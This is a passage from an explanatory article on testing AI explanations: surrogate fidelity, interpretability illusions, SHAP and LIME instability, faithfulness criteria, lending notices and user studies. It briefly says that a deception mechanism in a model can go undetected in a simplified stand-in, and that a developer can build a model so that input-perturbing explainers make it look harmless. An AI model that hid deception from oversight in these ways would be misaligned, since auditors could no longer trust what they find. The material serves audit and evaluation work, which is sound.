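- The term $\sinh(g_t)$ almost equals the gradient when it is small and grows much faster when it is large. Without the sum, a gradient of 0.1 would produce 11% of the largest step, a gradient of 1 would produce 90%, and a gradient of 2 practically all of it.
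- The sum combines the latest 20 gradients, after $\tanh$ has limited each of them to between −1 and 1. Zheng and colleagues label it "momentum", the standard technique of continuing in the direction of recent steps. They omit the values of $c_i$, so readers can't check this label. Negative weights would make the term oppose recent movement.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on rules they already knew. It recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a factor of 0.6, the weights on successively older gradients should be 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13, and the method found 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus a small extra term. It did less well on an invented rule, $g_t^2 + g_{t-1} + 2g_{t-2} + e^{g_{t-4}}$. Its formula kept the squared term almost exactly, but put the next two terms inside a $\tanh$, together with a small term for the gradient nine steps earlier.

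Zheng and colleagues consider this a faithful reproduction, and its $R^2$ is 0.98. But the true rule contains no $\tanh$, so anyone who interpreted the formula's $\tanh$ as clipping would report a mechanism that doesn't exist. The formula also replaces $e^{g}$ with $1 + g$, which is accurate only near zero. For a gradient of 3, $e^{g}$ is 20.1 and $1 + g$ is 4. The $\tanh$ and $\text{erfc}$ in the learned optimiser's formula could be misread in the same way, particularly because Zheng and colleagues included such functions in the search partly because they can limit large steps.

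A formula can also replace the learned optimiser it was distilled from. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, replacing one learned optimiser with its formula raised the error measure from 0.19 to 0.33, but replacing the best one raised it only from 0.08 to 0.09. The $R^2$ between that best optimiser and its formula was 0.88. Zheng and colleagues then retrained this formula's coefficients on a much larger image-recognition network. The network reached 95.40% accuracy with the retrained formula, against 95.31% with the best setting of ordinary gradient descent in their comparison. The retrained formula may be useful, but it is a new optimiser whose coefficients no longer describe the old one.

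### Opening a learned optimiser

Someone with access to a learned optimiser's internal state can look for mechanisms directly. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, did this for four optimisers, each trained on a different task. Each optimiser's state is a list of numbers that stores information about earlier gradients. If the state is fixed, the step depends only on the current gradient and can be plotted against it. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate.

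The curves flattened for large gradients, which amounts to clipping. After a run of gradients in one direction, the whole curve shifted up or down, so the optimiser would keep moving even if the gradient fell to zero, which is momentum. In two of the four optimisers, the slope changed over time even without any gradients as input, as it would under a learning-rate schedule. Large gradients also moved the optimiser's state to a region where the curve was less steep, which lowered the learning rate. Hand-designed optimisers such as RMSProp produce a similar effect in a different way.

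The momentum can be described exactly near a fixed point, a state $h^*$ that stays the same while the gradient is zero. Close to that point the state changes almost linearly:

$$h_{k+1} \approx h^* + J(h_k - h^*) + b\,g_k .$$

Here $J$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector. Along each eigenvector of $J$, the equation reduces to the formula for momentum, $v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k$, plus a constant. The eigenvalue $\beta$ determines how quickly a gradient's influence decays. With $\beta = 0.9$, the influence halves after about seven steps. In some of the learned optimisers, the eigenvalue exactly matched the best value the team had found by tuning ordinary momentum.

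Zheng and colleagues identified the same three mechanisms in their formula as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did: momentum, clipping and a decreasing step. The two groups studied different optimisers, but their agreement makes these mechanisms more credible because Maheswaranathan and colleagues' method doesn't start from a list of permitted functions.

They also found that the optimiser trained on digit recognition used different learning rates for different layers of the network. They stress that this is only a correlation, and that the optimiser may respond to some other quantity that varies between layers. Gradient size is one plausible candidate. They also write that they lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together.

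### Stand-ins that match only in familiar conditions

Dropping the last term of the test function leaves $\sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2$. This simplified function explains 99.99% of the variance while $x_3$ stays between −1 and 1, so a check on that range alone would find almost nothing wrong. Over the full range it explains 62%, and at the test function's maximum it gives 8 instead of 17.74.

Simplified neural networks can fail in the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences of nested brackets (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024). To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this with attention, a calculation that sets how much weight each earlier bracket receives. Friedman and colleagues simplified this calculation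 and measured how often the prediction changed.

They first reduced the internal vectors that determine attention from 32 dimensions to as few as four. The simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns, but often gave different answers on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. The reduced vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new patterns.

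Another simplification gave all the attention to a single bracket. It matched the original in every test except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified networks would therefore have underestimated the original in the earlier case and overestimated it in this one.

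Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one part of the network, its agreement with the original on names that had appeared earlier in the program fell to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no clear gap, so not every kind of new condition reduces agreement.

Surrogates that fit equally well can also disagree. *Position* (2026) describes a simulation in which a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees learned the function $\sin x_1 + 0.1x_2$ from noisy data with 20 inputs. Such models can make almost identical predictions on data like the training data but differ substantially in their slopes and in their predictions elsewhere. These differences matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to decide whether to raise or lower an input. A forest's predictions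 change in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, even where the true function is steep.

### What a stand-in shows about the original

Language model researchers now often build a readable replacement for part of a network and trace the computation through it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this primarily explains the replacement. They discuss an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the replacement, a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered Austin. The experimenters then suppressed the Texas feature and inserted one for California in the original model's internal state, and the model answered Sacramento.

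That intervention adds evidence because the effect appears in the original model. A replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't occur. Šekrst and Geld call this the best available standard. But the features still come from the replacement model, so they think intervention reduces the problem without removing it.

They are more critical of natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an internal state in English and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. A successful reconstruction shows that the text identifies the state, as a postcode identifies a street, but not that it correctly describes what the state does.

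Readable features also may not reflect what a network has learned. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used kind of replacement, represent each internal state with a few features from a large set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which sparse autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those fitted to trained networks. It also cites a finding that repeated fits to the same model and data produce different features. Similar internal patterns across models are also weak evidence of what the models have learned. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that attention patterns are highly consistent across language models of different sizes but uncorrelated with the measured effects of the inputs on the output.

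*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes that success on a substitute task supports stronger conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real objective. The power-grid tree doesn't meet this condition as an explanation of its teacher. A controller that relies on line loading and one that relies on topology can both keep the grid running, so good performance doesn't show which kind the teacher is.

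Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn particularly about negative findings. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a stand-in, the original may still have one, because the two can produce the same outputs by different computations. The researchers can conclude only that they did not find the mechanism in the stand-in.

Barez and colleagues suggest testing stand-ins with interchange interventions. The tester picks an internal quantity that the stand-in and the original model supposedly share, replaces its value in both with the value it has for a different input, and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. Friedman and colleagues' results are a good reason to include inputs unlike the training data.

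## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Most people who receive an explanation can't run interchange interventions, because these require access to the model's internal state. They can usually still rerun the explanation, try the system on new inputs and see whether the explanation helps anyone make a decision. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because there is no point running a user study on an explanation that changes with every rerun. If the explanation comes from a surrogate, checking the surrogate's accuracy on held-out data should come before all of these tests.

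### Repeating with new seeds and refitted models

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe a model that denies a loan to an applicant, Alice. SHAP's three main reasons were her credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. When they reran SHAP on the same model and application, the three main reasons were her savings, checking account and credit history.

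One team ran SHAP five times on each test case, with a new sample of 100 background points each time, and compared every pair of runs. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked input for a neural network differed in 42.9% of pairs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top input came first in 96 to 97% of runs. The overall distance between two sets of scores stayed below the team's threshold almost everywhere, even where the rankings changed a lot. A rerun should therefore compare whatever the reader will use, such as whether the same three reasons come back when a report lists three.

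For example, at the test function's maximum, $x_3$ leads $x_2$ by only 0.40. With 100 random background points, and every subset calculated exactly, their order would reverse in about 16% of runs, so two runs would rank them differently about 27% of the time. With 1,000 points, the order would reverse in about 0.1% of runs.

LIME's top inputs can also change from run to run. Chugh and colleagues compared the top five inputs from repeated LIME runs on four tabular datasets. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of inputs the lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists that share four of their five inputs score 0.67, so about one input in five typically changed. Five runs are a reasonable minimum for such a test. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME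 and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs gave slightly distorted values on one dataset.

Refitting the model tests whether the explanation depends on which of several equally good models the training produced. The cases to explain should stay the same. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the same data and explained the same test cases, 23% of pairs of inputs had an unstable order. When the data split changed with each model, the figure was 37%. A new seed doesn't always produce a new model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that boosted trees come out identical every time unless the training uses random subsets of the rows or columns, and it reports a check that its models differed. With LIME, one should first rerun the explainer on a single model to find out how much of the variation comes from LIME itself.

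A stable explanation can still be wrong, since an analyst who reuses one seed will get the same scores every time, including the same errors. Hwang and colleagues also tested a common shortcut that replaces the background data with a few cluster centres, and it made the runs much more alike. But for a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three inputs differed markedly from those calculated with the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples.

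### Changing inputs and checking the predictions

An explanation implies something about what the system would do if its inputs were different, and one can test that by changing them. Three common criteria do this in different ways. Let $s(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the probability of the predicted class. Let $\phi$ be the attribution scores and $R$ the set of inputs that the explanation names as important. Let $x^R$ be the case with only those inputs kept and the others reset to a reference, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the case with only those inputs reset. Then

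$$\begin{aligned}
\text{infidelity} &= \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],\\
\text{sufficiency} &= s(x) - s(x^R),\\
\text{comprehensiveness} &= s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).
\end{aligned}$$

Infidelity is the average squared error from using the scores to predict how the output responds to a set of input changes $I$, so lower is better. Sufficiency is how much the output drops when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept, so lower is better here too, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops when those inputs are removed, so higher is better.

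An explanation can pass one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose two inputs are true, the reference is false, and the explanation includes only $x_1$.

| Function | Output with only $x_1$ kept | Sufficiency | Output with only $x_1$ removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1 | 0 (best) | 1 | 0 (worst) |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 (worst) | 0 | 1 (best) |

For "or", $x_1$ alone guarantees an output of 1, but removing it changes nothing because $x_2$ is still true. For "and", removing $x_1$ changes the output to 0, but $x_1$ can't produce a 1 alone. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each input in both functions. If infidelity is measured by switching off one input at a time, it is 0.25 for both sets of scores. It would be zero only if the scores were 0 and 0 for "or", and 1 and 1 for "and". Neither pair adds up to the output of 1, so no method that satisfies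 the efficiency axiom could produce them.

The same thing happens with the three attributions calculated earlier for the test function's maximum. Each ranks a different pair of inputs highest. In this table, removing an input means setting it to 0, and infidelity treats each score as a prediction of how far the output falls when only that input is removed.

| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
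|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, uniform reference | $x_1, x_3$ | 20.5 | 7.00 | 10.74 |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0, 0) | $x_1, x_2$ | 15.8 | 9.74 | 17.74 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | $x_2, x_3$ | 27.0 | 10.74 | 16.74 |

The pair $x_1, x_3$ ranks best on sufficiency and worst on comprehensiveness. All three attributions are calculated correctly, so the disagreement comes entirely from the criteria. An analyst who chooses to report only one criterion therefore partly determines in advance which attribution ranks best.

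### Choosing among the criteria

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a function of four on-off inputs for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one of three explanations first. They argue that the disagreement isn't a measurement error that better metrics will remove. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but a list of important inputs is ambiguous about the model. A reader could take it to mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it.

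Their framework, from November 2026, splits any such criterion into three choices:

- The comparisons, meaning which changed versions of the case to run.
- The assessment, meaning which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation, meaning how to combine the results into one number, usually by averaging.

They rewrite eight published criteria in this form. Anyone using a criterion then has to justify each choice for the case at hand, based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

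Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. The duty comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is implemented by Regulation B. The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the official interpretation, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to select the reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the duty applies equally when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

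Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to write these notices with Shapley values. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues consider an approved profile well justified, since the notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving. A profile close to the approval threshold would be even better, because it shows applicants where they fell short. One example in the official interpretation compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every input.

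The Shapley rule's treatment of interactions is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score together but nothing alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice that lists the top two factors names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

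Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, correcting only one of two bad factors would change nothing, so both would rank as having no effect. The two versions of the penalty are the "and" and "or" functions discussed earlier. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of the notice don't settle which ranking is right. Naming the two factors as a single joint reason might avoid the difficulty, since the procedure already groups related inputs.

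The framework doesn't identify a best option, and the case study examines only the choice of comparisons, leaving the other two choices for later work. The framework does show which choices a lender would have to defend. A lender whose reasons change with the random seed, as Alice's did, would have trouble defending any of them, because two lists with nothing in common can hardly both be the principal reasons.

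### Metamorphic tests of SHAP and LIME

Software testers often don't know a program's correct output, but they can say how two outputs should be related. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb applied it to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models to predict California house prices from 8 inputs, and 85 to predict red wine quality from 11. They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. Then they shifted inputs by a fixed amount and counted how often five relations failed.

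| Relation that should hold | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-scored input moves the output more than the bottom-scored one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top input, it moves both outputs the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top inputs differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| Low-scored inputs have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
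| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores would break the first relation about half the time, so both methods carry information about which inputs matter most. Score sizes are much less reliable, and about three in ten low-scoring inputs still had a noticeable effect. The third row has a gap because LIME ranked the same input first for practically every wine model, which left almost no disagreements to test. Spieker and colleagues can't tell whether that input really dominates or LIME makes different models look alike.

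They warn that a violation doesn't always mean the explainer is wrong, and the test function provides an example. At its maximum, the exact Shapley values against the uniform reference rank $x_1$ first and $x_2$ last, but a small step in $x_2$ lowers the output more than the same step in $x_1$, so these correct scores fail the first relation. With a step of π/2, $x_1$ has the larger effect, and the scores pass. The step size should therefore match the changes the user has in mind. The impossibility results for feature attribution also imply that no complete and linear method can pass every test of this kind with small steps.

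Any such test needs a control, because an explanation can score well for reasons unrelated to its content. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation and measures how well it reproduces the black box. Before comparing methods, it scrambles the explanations and scores them again to check that the score depends on their content. In the comparison, SHAP scored highest, followed by accumulated local effects, partial dependence and LIME.

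### SHAP on features inside a language model

In their October 2026 study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed quantities inside a model instead of its inputs. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with a sparse autoencoder that represents the model's internal state as 32,768 features. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

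The correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. Both correlations were significant but weak. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was significant. The linear probe's weights, which take no extra work to obtain, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

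This result is less damaging for SHAP than it looks, for two reasons. First, the scores explain the probe, but the effects are those of the language model, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could correlate weakly with them. Second, Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over many reviews. For a linear probe, the averaged score is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in the test reviews and its mean in the background reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so this difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. That alone could explain why the averaged scores didn't predict direction. Scores for individual reviews did somewhat better.

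More generally, attribution methods can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. For the neural-network probe, correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but none of the three reached 0.3 with the measured effects. Someone who had checked SHAP only against the other two would have become too confident in all three.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on changes with a known cause, using 100 pairs of sentences. In some pairs they added a phrase with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in others they deleted the only word that carried sentiment. They measured how often SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 79% for additions but only 52% for deletions, although the language model's preference moved in the right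 direction in 77% of the deletions. A null result from SHAP is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

### Planting a known answer

An analyst can also run a whole procedure on the test function, from the trial design to the final scores, and compare the result with the exact answers. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses XAI-Bench, one of the larger collections of such problems. XAI-Bench draws inputs from a normal distribution and computes the output with a linear function, a non-linear additive function or a function with sudden steps. A method could pass the linear and additive tests without handling interactions, so the test problem should resemble the real one. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports from a controlled comparison on tabular data that no attribution method was best under all conditions, and warns against choosing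 one by reputation.

The planted answer must also address the question the explanation is meant to answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines an input's true importance as the change in output when someone intervenes on that input. The definition is sensible, but it favours methods that measure the same thing, for the reasons the "and" and "or" functions illustrate.

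Planting a pattern in the training data is riskier than planting it in the model, because the trained model may rely on something else, and an explainer that correctly reports this would fail the test. To avoid this, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the trained image classifier in one experiment with a formula that outputs the share of the object's pixels still visible. The correct explanation is then known for certain, although the formula is much simpler than a real classifier.

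An engineer who has only an optimiser's log can test an explanation without running new trials by adding a known effect to the recorded scores. For example, one could add 5 to every score where $x_2$ is positive, refit the surrogate and repeat the explanation. Against a uniform reference, the Shapley value of $x_2$ at the maximum should rise by 2.5, because half of the reference points also receive the extra 5. If it doesn't, the surrogate or the sampling is at fault. If the search tried only positive values of $x_2$, all the scores rise equally and the explanation doesn't change, which shows that the engineer can't detect such an effect from this log, even when it is large.

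Another useful test is to add a dummy input of random numbers to the log. The importance the procedure assigns to this input is an estimate of how much it assigns to noise.

### Measuring whether people decide better

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be of no use to its reader. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports an audit of eight versions of Shapley values that differed mainly in how they removed inputs. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short reasons in words. They marked whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

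No version made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, with the odds of a correct decision between 0.76 and 1.19 times those with no explanation. Three versions clearly raised confidence. Conditional replacement multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, a version based on counterfactuals by 1.55, and a fixed reference at the average by 1.49. Standard measures of explanation quality, including one related to comprehensiveness, didn't predict which explanations people would find clearer or more convincing.

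The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, since one version had a factor of 1.02. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the version with the best accuracy, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. To produce scores quickly, the team trained neural networks to approximate the Shapley values. The two versions that raised confidence most, conditional replacement and the counterfactual version, were the two that the networks approximated worst, which makes the confidence result more worrying. The approximation agreed with a slower calculation about the top input only 63% of the time for conditional replacement and 53% for the counterfactual version, against 80% or more for the other six.

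*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) reports another experiment, which separates the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, but the explanation did not raise it further. Their average confidence hardly changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted its answers.

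Explanations don't always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none, and average confidence in the three conditions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Explanations can also affect accuracy. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), the choice of explanation method made a significant difference to how accurately 42 people judged images, but not to how long they took. People can check an explanation of an image against what they see, which is much harder with a table of numbers.

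Whether a more faithful explanation helps people more needs its own test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one with 200 people and a simulated AI whose rule the researchers knew. Each participant saw a wavy line with one region highlighted and had to predict which of two classes the AI would choose. The correct class depended on whether a particular stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. The highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, each person made 20 predictions without feedback.

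| Highlighting on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations in the bottom two rows barely helped, even though most of the highlighting was in the right place. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect highlighting, many participants stayed near chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. Asking users whether an explanation was helpful is therefore a poor test, particularly when the explanation is bad.

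All these participants were judging classifications. The exosuit study tested explanations of an optimiser, but with a simulated human partner, so it doesn't show how real people respond to them. An engineering team could run a small study on past problems whose outcomes it already knows. Some engineers would get the recommended setting alone, some the setting with its explanation, and some the setting with a scrambled explanation. If the scrambled explanation raises confidence as much as the real one, the engineers are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

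### Precautions for an auditor

An auditor can't assume, as we have so far, that the people producing the explanation have no reason to mislead anyone. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the ambiguity of post hoc explanations lets a provider pick one that is difficult to contest, without making any false calculations. On the test function, for example, whoever chooses the reference can decide whether $x_1$ gets the highest score or none. A developer can also build a model so that explanation methods that perturb inputs make it look harmless.

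The auditor, not the organisation under audit, should therefore choose the reference data and the tests. Before anyone sees the scores, the auditor should fix the removal rule, the number of reruns, the criterion of faithfulness and the result that would count as a failure. The auditor should also query the system in use with realistic cases that the provider hasn't seen, and compare its decisions when one input changes. If those comparisons contradict the explanation, the auditor should rely on the comparisons.
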